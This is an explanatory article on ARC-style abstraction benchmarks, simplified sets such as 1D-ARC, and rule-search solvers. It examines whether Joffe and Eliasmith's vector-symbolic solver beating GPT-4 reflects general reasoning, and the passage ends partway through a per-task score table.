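# ARC-style abstraction benchmarks and the claim that small programs outperform large language models on them

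## ARC tasks and the ability they are meant to test

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI) is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of general intelligence in machines. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", that share one hidden rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Researchers have built many programs only for such puzzles, and often compare them with large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

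*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025), a paper from the University of Waterloo, makes a typical comparison. Its solver scored 83.1% on 1D-ARC, a simplified version of the test in which every grid is a single row of cells. It outperformed GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, on these tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing. It also scored 94.5% on Sort-of-ARC, another simplified set, but only 10.8% on the original ARC's training tasks and 3.0% on its harder evaluation tasks.

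All four numbers are in the paper's abstract, but the percentages alone are not enough to show whether the small solver's win over GPT-4 says anything about reasoning in general. That depends on how the researchers presented the puzzles to GPT-4, what they counted as a correct answer, and how much knowledge of such puzzles they had built into their own program. It also depends on whether the program found the real rule or something that happened to give the right grid, and whether any of the lead survives on harder tasks or against a newer model. Judging these points requires a clear picture of the puzzles and of what Chollet wanted them to measure.

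### The format of a task

An ARC task contains several demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and at least one test input for which the solver must produce the output. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) says tasks typically have two to five demonstration pairs. Joffe and Eliasmith counted a median of three in the original training tasks, and nearly always a single test input. A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, but is usually closer to 10 by 10. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, which a computer receives as the digits 0 to 9 and a person sees as colours. The colours have no meaning, so no rule depends on orange being a mixture of red and yellow.

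The solver must build the output grid from scratch, including its height and width. An answer counts only if the size and every cell are correct (exact-match scoring), and the official rules allow two attempts per test input. Raven's Progressive Matrices, the older intelligence test that inspired ARC, provides candidate answers, so guesses are sometimes right. In ARC, there are 10<sup>100</sup> ways to fill a 10 by 10 grid with ten colours.

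The rules vary a lot. In one task, grey lines divide the grid into black regions, each with one coloured cell at its centre. The solver must fill each region with a colour that depends on that cell, such as pink if the cell is blue or orange if it is red. In another, the solver must colour the shortest stripe red and the tallest blue.

Here is a much smaller task, invented for illustration, with 0 as the empty background:

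```
Pair A      0 2 0        0 0 0
            0 0 0   ->   0 0 0
            0 0 0        0 2 0

Pair B      0 0 0        0 0 0
            3 0 0   ->   0 0 0
            0 0 0        3 0 0

Test input  0 0 4
            0 0 0   ->   ?
            1 0 0
            0 0 5
```

Pair A alone fits at least four rules: the 2 moves down two rows, the 2 falls to the bottom edge, the whole grid flips upside down, or the whole grid rotates 180 degrees. Pair B rules out three of these. The 3 starts one row above the bottom, so it can't move down two rows. Flipping the grid would leave the 3 where it is, and rotating the grid would move it to the right-hand side. The remaining rule, falling to the bottom edge, fits both pairs.

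The test input is taller than the demonstration grids, which does no harm to this rule, but it also has a complication that neither pair covers: the 4 and the 5 share a column. Strictly speaking, both pairs are consistent with a rule under which the 4 drops to the bottom row and wipes out the 5. Most people would never consider it. They would treat the cells as solid things, let the 4 come to rest on top of the 5, and answer:

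```
            0 0 0
            0 0 0
            0 0 4
            1 0 5
```

A solver that wiped out the 5 would have ten of the twelve cells right and would score nothing.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The solver's knowledge that objects are solid comes from outside the demonstration pairs. Chollet designed ARC around the question of how much prior knowledge a solver may use.

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, skill at any one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. A program can play Go better than any human, for example, and be unable to do anything else. The formal version of the definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Under this version, a system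 is more intelligent if it can handle tasks further from anything it has met before while using less prior knowledge and experience. Two systems with the same test score can therefore differ greatly in intelligence.

A test built on this definition has to limit practice and prior knowledge, or at least make them equal for everyone who takes it. Each task therefore gives only a few demonstration pairs, because nobody can learn a rule statistically from three examples in the way a neural network learns to recognise cats from thousands of photographs. Each task also has a new rule, so that solving one does not provide a ready-made answer to the next. People wrote all of the tasks by hand to keep them varied.

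A solver may assume only the core knowledge priors, a short list that Chollet took from developmental psychology. Joffe and Eliasmith describe four of them. Objectness means seeing a grid as a collection of things that hold together, persist and interact, which kept the 4 from passing through the 5. Goal-directedness means seeing a thing as if it were trying to get somewhere. The other two are elementary number sense, including counting and comparing, and simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation and scaling. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), children typically have all these priors before the age of four. That report covers the first competition of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmark. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, since either would favour solvers who had read more.

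A high score was meant to show that a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples, as a person can. It shows this only if the system has not seen the tasks before and its developers have not trained it on very similar ones. Both conditions have been hard to meet. In the first public competition, in 2020, the best single entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. Chollet and colleagues report that the successful entries mostly used brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made operations until one fitted. About half of the hidden tasks could therefore be solved with little of the ability they were meant to test. Developers can also have a language model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, and train on the solutions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes that something like this has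 happened with the leading models, whether by accident or on purpose.

Specialised solvers, which researchers build or train only for ARC-style tasks, raise a related difficulty. The foundation excludes them from the official leaderboard of its newest benchmark because, it says, their scores partly measure the intelligence of their designers. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver, for example, chooses from a fixed list of operations. One of these, GRAVITY, moves an object in a given direction until it touches another object or the edge of the grid, which would be enough to solve the task above. Including such an operation is defensible, because people also bring knowledge of falling and touching to the test, and a program has to get its core knowledge from somewhere. But the two researchers also write that they designed the operations to capture human intuitions "commonly appearing in ARC-AGI". Someone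 who has studied the published tasks will tend to write the operations those tasks need, so it is hard to say where core knowledge stops and preparation for the test begins.

### Induction and transduction

A solver can produce an output grid in two basic ways. Induction means writing down an explicit rule and running it on the test input. For the task above, the rule might be one line of code that moves every coloured cell down until something blocks it. Transduction means predicting the output grid directly, without stating a rule.

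Induction lets a solver check its work before answering, by discarding any rule that fails to reproduce one of the demonstration pairs. People can also read the rule that remains. A general programming language such as Python can express any rule that an ARC task might use, but the number of possible programs to search is enormous. A domain-specific language (DSL), a short fixed list of operations like GRAVITY, makes the search far smaller but cannot express some rules. A transductive solver avoids this trade-off, but it produces only a grid, with no rule to check or read.

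By the 2024 competition, researchers had seen that induction and transduction solve noticeably different tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that the best purely inductive and purely transductive entries each scored around 40%, while the top scores, some above 50%, came from systems that combined the two methods.

Language models can attempt ARC tasks by transduction or induction, which matters for any claim to have beaten one. These models take in and return text, and their usefulness comes from training on a very broad collection of writing and computer code. GPT-4 was not designed for coloured grids. The simplest way to test such a model on ARC is transduction, in which the tester writes each grid as rows of digits and asks for the output grid in the same form. A model that can write code can also do induction. Ryan Greenblatt, an entrant in 2024, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of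 Python programs for each task, tested them on the demonstration pairs and had the model repair the most promising failures. According to Chollet and colleagues, this method scored 43% on a set of 100 unpublished tasks, while GPT-4o scored 5% on the same set when the organisers asked it directly for the output grid. Greenblatt's method used far more computing, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of method alone, but it does show that GPT-4o's score on ARC depends on how the model is used.

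### Public, semi-private and private tasks

The original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks, of which the foundation publishes 800. Half of the published tasks are fairly easy training tasks that introduce the format and the core knowledge priors. The other 400 are harder and form the public evaluation set, which researchers can use to test their own systems. Both of Joffe and Eliasmith's ARC-AGI-1 scores come from these 800 published tasks.

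The other 200 tasks are unpublished. The organisers use 100 of them, the semi-private set, to test commercial language models. These models run only on their owners' servers, so the tasks must be sent to those servers and may leak. The remaining 100 form the private set, for which entrants submit their programs and the organisers run them on a machine with no internet connection. A company that will not hand over its model cannot take part, so the headline scores of specialised solvers and language models often come from different sets of tasks.

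The public and semi-private evaluation sets do not seem to be equally hard. In 2024 a system by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues solved 62.8% of the public tasks and 47.5% of the semi-private ones, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21% and 14%, though Greenblatt's method did about equally well on both. A lower score on the semi-private set might mean that a system was in some way tuned to the published tasks, or only that the unpublished tasks are harder, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell which. Even the fully private set has leaked some information, because each score reveals a little about the tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors received some 10,000 scores on the same hundred tasks between 2020 and 2024.

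### Three versions and their human results

People find ARC easy by most accounts, but their measured success rate depends on the method of scoring. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) gave the 800 published tasks of ARC-AGI-1 to 1,729 paid online workers, with ten to twelve people on each task and three attempts per person. The average success rate was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. With only one attempt, the evaluation figure falls to 47.8%. A quarter of the people in the evaluation group left before finishing, so the true three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on what one assumes about the tasks they skipped. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person. When a paper compares its solver with "human performance", it could therefore be using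 the average worker's score, which is roughly two thirds on the harder tasks, or the share of tasks that at least one of about ten workers solved, which is nearly all.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the grid format, but its tasks combine several interacting rules, or use rules that apply differently depending on something else in the grid. Its makers chose the tasks to resist brute-force search and tested candidates on 407 members of the public. Chollet and colleagues report that these people solved 62% of the test pairs they attempted, and 66% on the tasks that remained after selection. The 100% figure often given for humans on this version reflects the makers' rule of keeping a task only if at least two people had solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, notes that solving part of a task was enough to count, and that there is no record of anyone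 solving the whole semi-private set.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by acting. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a representative human new to the game needed by the number the system needed, then squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions on a level that the human finished in 10 gets (10/100)<sup>2</sup>, or 1%, for that level. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Here too, the claim that humans can solve everything is true because of how the games were selected, and it is weak evidence of how an average person would do across the whole set.

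The leading language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that by early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special test set-up, and that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

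## How 1D-ARC and other simplified test sets are made

1D-ARC dates from 2023, when language models did much worse at ARC than they do now. A group at the University of Toronto wanted to know why the models struggled. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 fifty of the easiest ARC tasks, chosen from those that ARGA, an earlier program by some of the same researchers, could already solve with just 15 functions. GPT-4 solved at most 13 of the fifty, and its score varied with how the group wrote the grids as text.

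### Objects split across lines of text

The researchers suspected that the text format was causing the trouble. A language model receives a grid row by row, as one long string. The cells of a horizontal bar stay next to each other in this string, but the cells of a vertical bar end up apart:

```
Horizontal bar       Vertical bar

0 0 0 0 0            0 0 2 0 0
0 2 2 2 0            0 0 2 0 0
0 0 0 0 0            0 0 2 0 0

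As text:
00000 02220 00000    00200 00200 00200
```

To test this, they took three kinds of task (filling objects, moving them and piling them up) and generated 50 horizontal and 50 vertical versions of each, which differed only in orientation. GPT-4 solved 46 of the horizontal filling tasks and 1 of the vertical ones. It solved 32 of the horizontal piling tasks and 12 of the horizontal moving tasks, but none of the vertical versions of either.

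The group then used ARGA to find the objects in each grid, and gave GPT-4 a list of them instead of the rows of cells. With this list, GPT-4 solved 48 horizontal and 49 vertical filling tasks, and most of the gap also disappeared for the other two kinds of task. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had been failing to group cells into objects. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 still failed more than half of the moving tasks even with the list.

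1D-ARC avoids the problem by reducing every grid to a single row, so the cells of an object are always next to each other in the text. Xu and colleagues intended it as an easier test for language models, and GPT-4 did better on it than on the fifty ARC tasks, though its score was far from perfect. This is the set on which Joffe and Eliasmith's solver beat GPT-4.

### One rule per generator

Xu and colleagues took an existing ARC task, worked out its solution and the core knowledge it requires, designed a one-row version, and repeated the process. In one ARC task, for example, grey objects turn green, red or blue depending on whether they have two, three or four cells, so solving it requires objectness and counting. The one-row version also requires both, since blocks of cells change colour according to their length. It loses shape, because a block in a single row has little besides a colour,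 a length and a position.

For each rule, the group wrote a generator, a short program that makes random inputs, applies the rule to get the correct outputs, and groups the results into tasks. The settings include the maximum row width, number of objects and object size. Raising them gives longer and more crowded rows under the same rule. Several generators can also run one after another, so that the solver has to move the objects and then change their colours, for instance.

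The published set has 900 tasks, split into 18 types with one rule and 50 random tasks each. Every task has three demonstration pairs and one test input. In five types, a block moves one, two or three cells, two cells towards a target, or until it touches something, depending on the type. In three types, blocks change colour according to their length. The other ten involve filling, hollowing out, reflecting, scaling, copying patterns and removing stray cells.

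Mesnage, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Inductive Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, print some of the tasks as rows of digits. This one comes from the type in which a block moves by two cells:

```
Pair A      0333000  ->  0003330
Pair B      2220000  ->  0022200
Pair C      3330000  ->  0033300

Test input  4440000  ->  ?
```

In all three pairs the block moves two cells to the right, so the answer is 0044400. Pairs B and C would also fit a rule that moves the block to the middle of the row, but pair A rules this out because its block ends up off-centre.

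The next task has wider rows and more objects:

```
Pair A      0666600600666000  ->  0555500300333000
Pair B      0006600666660000  ->  0005500333330000
Pair C      0006660660666600  ->  0003330550555500

Test input  0006666006660066  ->  ?
```

Each block of 6s stays in place but turns into 5s if it has an even number of cells and 3s if it has an odd number. In pair A, the block of four becomes 5s, while the blocks of one and three become 3s. In pair B, the block of two becomes 5s and the block of five becomes 3s. Pair C fits the same rule. The test input has blocks of four, three and two, so the answer is 0005555003330055.

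Both tasks have shortcuts. In the first, the test input is the same as pairs B and C except for its colour, so a solver could copy the output of pair B and replace the 2s with 4s. In the second, every block length in the test input already appears in the demonstration pairs, so a solver could match each length to a colour without checking whether it is odd or even. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver does not explicitly count an object's cells, yet it solved 96% of tasks of this type, so it may well have matched blocks to ones it had already seen.

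### What other simplified sets keep and remove

Other researchers have simplified ARC in different ways. The table lists the best-known sets, with the original training tasks for comparison. The last column gives the share of tasks that Joffe and Eliasmith's solver got completely right.

| Test set | Tasks | Grids | Rules | Solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | 400 | up to 30 by 30 | a new one for each task | 10.8% |
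| ConceptARC | 176 | various sizes | varied, within 16 concepts | 11.4% |
| Mini-ARC | 149 | 5 by 5 | varied | 13.4% |
| KidsARC | 17 | 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 | simple | 57.7% |
| 1D-ARC | 900 | a single row | 18 | 83.1% |
| Sort-of-ARC | 1,000 | 20 by 20 | one, with different details | 94.5% |

The solver did well on the sets with few rules, even when the grids were large. The comparison is rough because those rules are also simpler, and the solver's list of operations covers most of them.

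Results on Mini-ARC show that grid size matters little by itself. Subin Kim and colleagues wrote its tasks by hand in 2022, keeping ARC's open-ended variety of rules but shrinking every grid to 5 by 5 cells. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver scored only slightly higher on Mini-ARC than on the ARC training tasks. So did GPT-4 when Xu and colleagues gave it the grids as plain text, solving 35 of the 149 Mini-ARC tasks (23%) and 81 of the 400 ARC training tasks (20%).

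Sort-of-ARC, by Rim Assouel and colleagues, has large grids but almost no variety. Each grid contains three objects, each of which fits in a 3-by-3 square. The solver must always move the objects of a certain colour or shape by one cell in one of four directions and leave the rest alone. It gets five demonstration pairs to work out which objects move and in which direction. This tests little more than whether a solver can learn a condition and attach an action to it.

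ConceptARC stays much closer to the original ARC. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, pointed out that a solver may get a counting task right without being able to count, by producing the correct grid some other way. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten tasks for each by hand, with three test inputs per task. One extra, very simple task per concept brings the total to 176.

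The tasks on sameness vary a lot. In one, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape. In another, it must keep only the lines running in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver must copy both halves if they are identical and only the left half otherwise. A solver that gets most of the ten tasks right probably has some general grasp of sameness. Solving a thousand random versions of the first task would be much weaker evidence of that. The three researchers doubted that a program could invent such varied tasks unless it already understood the concept.

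KidsARC, which Opiełka and colleagues designed to study how children approach ARC, gives only one demonstration pair per task. A single pair often fits several rules, so the score depends partly on whether the solver prefers the same rule as the people who wrote the test. The set also has only 17 tasks. Joffe and Eliasmith presented some of them in two ways, which made 26 items, so each item was worth nearly four percentage points.

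A set that is easy for one solver can be hard for another. In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) trained a small language model on ARC-style tasks that scored 97% on both Mini-ARC and ConceptARC but only 46% on 1D-ARC. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver had roughly the opposite results. The difference probably comes largely from what each solver's developers had prepared it for. A high score on one simplified set is weak evidence of how the same solver would do on another.

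### Generators that imitate existing tasks

Researchers can also get more test material by writing generators for existing tasks. Moffitt's *ARC-GEN* (2025), from Google, provides generators for all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. The project's code page, Google's *ARC-GEN* (2025), has listed another 500 tasks from ARC-AGI-2 since March 2026.

Moffitt wanted the new examples to resemble the originals as closely as possible. In one task, three pink rectangles, some with holes, lie on a cyan background of 15 by 15 cells. The solver must draw a green border around each rectangle and colour the holes yellow. The generator picks random positions and sizes, tries again if the rectangles overlap, and draws the input and output grids. To check the generators, Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that make each one reproduce all of its task's original pairs.

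This check guards against a generator that is too narrow. If the rectangles never had holes, a program that only drew borders would seem to have solved the task. But a generator can also be broader than the original task. RE-ARC, an earlier project by Michael Hodel, covers the same 400 tasks but allows more variation in features such as the number and colours of rectangles and the size of the grid. Moffitt ran solution programs from a third project, BARC, on examples from both generators. Their success rate was 100% on ARC-GEN's examples and 3.7% on RE-ARC's. Results on generated versions of a task therefore depend a great deal on which generator produced them.

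*ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how the pairs within a task fit together. A generator that draws each pair separately can accidentally produce an ambiguous task. If pair A in the first 1D-ARC task above had been like pairs B and C, all the pairs would have fit both "move two cells" and "move to the middle".

Each of the 461 ARC-TGI generators makes the inputs, applies the rule, then checks the whole task and starts again if the task fails. The test input can't introduce a colour that the solver needed to see in the demonstration pairs, and those pairs must cover every variation that matters. If a rule treats 3-by-3 objects differently from 5-by-5 ones, for example, both sizes have to appear in the pairs. People also looked through samples from every generator and corrected the code. *PotARCin* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which a second team member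 inspected at least 50 generated examples of each task.

### Nine hundred tasks but only 18 rules

The 900 tasks in 1D-ARC are built from 18 types, whereas ARC has a new rule for every task. A programmer can read the list of types, write an operation for each, and have a program try the operations on a task's three demonstration pairs until one fits. Such a program would solve nearly all of the tasks but might be useless for anything else.

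The program would still have to work out which rule applied and fill in details such as the colours, so a high score mainly shows that it can recognise and apply operations its developers already knew about. Joffe and Eliasmith themselves write that 1D-ARC tests "the application of particular operations". The 18 task types are also less varied than the number suggests, since three of them differ only in whether the block moves by one, two or three cells. Because so many tasks share a rule, the 900 results are less independent than they look, which affects the margin of error.

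The two researchers' results fit this reading. Their solver scored 90% or more on 14 of the 18 task types, and 46%, 32%, 28% and 12% on the other four. The two lowest scores were on the types that require reflection, which the solver has no operation for. Adding a reflection operation that always worked would raise the total from 83% to about 92%, but the solver would be no better at handling a rule that nobody had foreseen.

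Chaining the generators would make the test harder. None of the 18 published types combines a movement with a change of colour, although Xu and colleagues built their generators to allow this. Joffe and Eliasmith say that their solver can't apply successive operations to the same object, though it can sometimes get round this by drawing a new object from scratch. It is hard to tell from the published tasks how much this limitation matters.

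According to Lehmann and colleagues, adding tasks from one generator mainly adds variety within a rule, and only adding generators increases the variety of rules. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on tasks from 200 generators. Its accuracy on fresh tasks from the same generators rose from 6% to 17%, more than three times its accuracy on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The evaluation tasks may also be harder, so unfamiliar rules might not explain the whole gap. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) makes the related point that a high total can come from repeated success on a few generators. For 1D-ARC, the scores for each task type are therefore more informative than the overall percentage.

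### What simplified sets are good for

Simplified sets are most useful for finding out why a solver fails. Joffe and Eliasmith's score of 3.0% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks amounts to 12 tasks out of 400, and a score that low gives almost no information about what went wrong with the other 388. Moskvichev and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that ARC might be too hard to reveal real progress.

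On Sort-of-ARC, by contrast, the same solver got every task right when the condition was a colour and 89% when it was a shape. Because nothing else differed, the researchers could trace the errors to how the solver compares shapes. For example, if the rule was to move O-shaped objects and the demonstration pairs included no similar shape, the solver might also move U-shaped ones.

ConceptARC allows this kind of diagnosis for a wider range of abilities. The program that won the 2020 ARC competition solved 77% of the test inputs about extending something to a boundary, but only 23% of those about copying. People found the two concepts about equally easy, scoring 93% and 94%, so the program's low score on copying suggests a gap in the program.

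Unlike a fixed set of puzzles, a generator lets researchers test the same rule many times. Lehmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a language model from Alibaba, about 50 tasks from each of 200 generators. The model solved at least one task from 148 generators, but it solved more than 80% of the tasks from only 16. Testing a single task per generator could easily have given the wrong idea of which rules the model could handle.

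A test set can also have both many rules and many tests of each. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, and allows only the combinations that fit a given concept. They used it to make 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, which partly answers the earlier doubt that a program could produce such variety. They still had to check every task by hand, and corrected the 6.2% they found to be inconsistent or ambiguous.

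Each of these tasks has ten test inputs, while a 1D-ARC task has one. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual test inputs right. Every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

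## Solvers that search for a rule in a hand-made language

The simplest rule-search program tries operations from a list until one fits the demonstration pairs. Most early ARC solvers worked this way, and Joffe and Eliasmith's solver is a more selective version. The developers decide in advance what counts as an object and which operations the program may use, so they do much of the work of solving a task before the program receives it.

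### How the search works

In one ARC task, several grey objects lie on a black background. Those with six cells turn red, and the others turn blue. A rule-search program first groups the cells into objects, for instance by treating touching cells of the same colour as one object. It then lists possible actions, such as "turn every grey object red" or "move every six-cell object up by one". Each action combines an operation from the DSL with the objects it applies to and any other settings.

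The program applies each entry to the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. No single entry solves this task, so the program tries sequences of entries. The sequence "Turn objects without six cells blue, then turn objects with six cells red" reproduces every demonstration pair, so the program runs it on the test input.

With b entries to choose from at each step, there are b<sup>d</sup> possible sequences of d steps:

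| Entries per step | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 225 | 3,375 | 50,625 |
| 42 | 42 | 1,764 | 74,088 | 3.1 million |
| 300 | 300 | 90,000 | 27 million | 8.1 billion |

The last row is the most realistic, because even 15 operations become 300 entries if each has 20 possible settings. At a thousand programs a second, a computer would need about three months to check all 8.1 billion. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) notes that searches of this kind often stop at three or four steps.

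A larger language can express more rules, but it also makes each of them harder to find. In *NSA*, Batorski, Brinkmann and Swoboda (2026) added 15 operations to ARGA, more than doubling its total, and kept its search method. The number of tasks solved fell from 50 to 6 on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but rose from 9 to 22 on the 400 public evaluation tasks. They attribute the drop to the larger search, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the same change helped on the evaluation tasks. They then trained a small neural network to suggest which operations a task needed, so that the search had fewer to try. With the same limit of 30 minutes per task, this solved 78 training tasks and 75 evaluation tasks.

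### The 2020 winner and ARGA

The program that won the 2020 competition is usually called Icecuber, after its developer's username. The developer solved ARC tasks by hand and turned the solutions into operations. Xu and colleagues say the program has 42 functions. Hocquette and Cropper (2024), in *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis*, say 142, perhaps because they count different settings of the same function separately. Accounts also differ on whether the developer worked through 100 tasks or 200.

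Icecuber applies its functions to the input grid and then to the results, building a large collection of grids and pieces of grids. It can then stack several pieces on top of each other to make the output, which Ferré thinks was a key reason for its success. When Ferré ran the published code, it scored 44.7% on the training tasks and 30.8% on the public evaluation tasks, compared with 20.6% on the private set in the competition. The scores may have fallen because the functions suited the tasks its developer had studied, though the evaluation tasks are also harder.

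*Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022) presents ARGA, a solver with a more compact language of 15 functions. ARGA turns each grid into a graph whose nodes are objects and whose links join objects that share a row or column. Four filters select objects by their own colour or size, or by a neighbour's. The other eleven functions transform the selected objects, for example by recolouring, moving, rotating or flipping them.

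ARGA saves time by continuing from whichever partial program has produced outputs closest to the correct ones, compared cell by cell. It also looks for properties that stay the same in every demonstration pair and drops operations that would change them. In the task with the grey objects, nothing moves in any pair, so ARGA drops every operation that would move something. If two sequences of operations lead to the same result, it continues from only one of them.

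The three researchers compared the two programs on 160 ARC tasks about recolouring, moving or extending objects. ARGA solved 57 and Icecuber solved 64. On the tasks it solved, ARGA generated an average of about 7,500 partial results before finding the answer, while Icecuber generated 2.25 million. ARGA was still slower, averaging 179 seconds compared with 77 for Icecuber, partly because its developers wrote it in a slower programming language.

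Icecuber also more often than ARGA fitted the demonstration pairs without finding the right rule. It reproduced all the pairs in 79 tasks but got only 64 test inputs right, while ARGA reproduced them in 63 tasks and got 57 right. A program with many functions to combine has more ways of fitting two or three examples by accident.

### The stages of Joffe and Eliasmith's solver

Joffe and Eliasmith wanted a solver that worked more like a person, who considers only a few ideas and quickly dismisses most of them. Their program therefore works out what happens to each object in the demonstration pairs, and then when it happens, before producing an answer, rather than running through whole sequences of operations.

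The solver describes every object by its colour, centre and shape, and uses a vector symbolic algebra to store each of these as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Similar shapes and nearby positions get similar vectors, but different colours get dissimilar ones. The solver can compare two objects with one quick calculation, which gives a result near 1 if they are almost identical and near 0 if they have nothing in common. The encoding is fixed in advance, so the solver needs no training before it sees a task.

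It has six definitions of an object to choose from:

- cells of one colour that touch at an edge or corner
- cells of one colour that touch at an edge
- an unbroken vertical run of one colour
- an unbroken horizontal run of one colour
- all cells of one colour, wherever they are
- each coloured cell by itself

In 1D-ARC, where a grid has only one row, there are only three ways to define an object: as an unbroken block, as all cells of one colour or as a single cell. The solver tries the most promising definition first, preferring those that give few objects and clearly match each output object to one input object. If that definition fails or needs overly complicated actions, the solver tries the next.

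The DSL has eleven operations. IDENTITY leaves an object unchanged. RECOLOUR, RECENTRE and RESHAPE change its colour, centre and shape. MOVE shifts it by a set amount, GRAVITY moves it until it touches something, and GROW stretches it until it touches something. FILL fills in its shape, HOLLOW empties it out, and EXTRACT shrinks the grid around the object. GENERATE draws a new object of any colour and shape anywhere.

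For each output object, the solver finds the most similar input object and looks for operations that could turn it into the output object. It considers only operations that affect the property in which the two differ most. Usually, several operations fit. In one ARC task, for example, four corner-shaped pieces scattered around a grid form a hollow square in a smaller grid. In the first demonstration pair, the red piece can be described as moving by a certain amount or as moving to the upper right corner.

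Joffe and Eliasmith's solver chooses between such descriptions by looking for the simplest set of actions that explains every output object. Each object has a list of actions that would explain it, and the chosen set must contain at least one action from every list. This is known as the minimum hitting set problem. The solver adds a penalty for each different operation and each different setting, then finds the set with the lowest total penalty. In the example, the exact movement of the red piece explains only one of the eight output pieces in the two demonstration pairs. "Go to the upper right corner" explains two, one in each pair. Four RECENTRE actions, one for each corner, explain all eight, so the solver prefers them to any set of movements.

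Next, the solver has to learn when each action applies. If an operation applied to every input object, it needs no condition. Otherwise, the solver trains a very small neural network, with a single layer, to recognise the objects concerned. The network learns a prototype, a kind of average example, and measures each object's similarity to it. If s is this similarity, the network gives the probability that the operation applies as

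p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(s − t)</sup>)

where t is the learned threshold and k sets how sharply the probability changes around it. The solver applies the operation if p is above 50%.

With only a few examples, a network can easily learn to rely on an irrelevant detail. The solver therefore tests which properties matter by training on all but one of the demonstration pairs, checking the prediction on the pair it left out, and repeating this for each pair. It finds the settings of an operation in a similar way. If a setting was always the same, or always matched a property of the input object, the solver uses that value or property. Otherwise it trains another single-layer network to predict the setting.

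To answer, the solver divides the test input into objects using the chosen definition and checks each object against each rule. Every rule that applies adds an object to the output grid. If no rule applies to an object, that object disappears.

### One "move" task from start to finish

The 1D-ARC task shown earlier, in which a block moves by two cells, shows how these stages fit together:

```
Pair A      0333000  ->  0003330
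Pair B      2220000  ->  0022200
Pair C      3330000  ->  0033300

Test input  4440000  ->  ?
```

The input and output rows have the same length in every pair, so the solver predicts that the test output will also have seven cells. When unbroken blocks count as objects, each grid contains only one, so the input object can only match the output object. In each pair, the object keeps its colour and shape, and only its centre changes.

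The solver measures positions from the middle of the row, so a block centred one cell to the left of the middle is at −1. MOVE and RECENTRE can both explain what happened:

| Pair | Centre before | Centre after | Setting for MOVE | Setting for RECENTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

MOVE needs one setting to cover all three pairs, while RECENTRE needs two. GRAVITY doesn't fit, because the blocks stop before they reach the edge. GENERATE could draw each output block from scratch, but it would need different colours and positions. The simplest explanation is a single action, MOVE by +2. Without pair A, MOVE and RECENTRE would each need one setting, so the solver couldn't rank one above the other.

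Every input block moved by the same amount, so the solver doesn't train any networks for this task. It finds one block in the test input, centred at −2, moves it to 0 and outputs 0044400, which is correct.

### Scores with and without a matching operation

The table pairs the 18 types of 1D-ARC task with the operations that seem to fit them best. Joffe and Eliasmith discuss only some of these pairings, so several are inferences from the descriptions of the tasks and operations.

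| Task type | Likely operation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1, Move 2, Move 3 | MOVE | 100% each |
| Move 2 Towards | MOVE | 98% |
| Move Dynamic (until contact) | GRAVITY | 90% |
| Scaling | GROW | 96% |
| Fill | FILL | 100% |
| Padded Fill | FILL | 46% |
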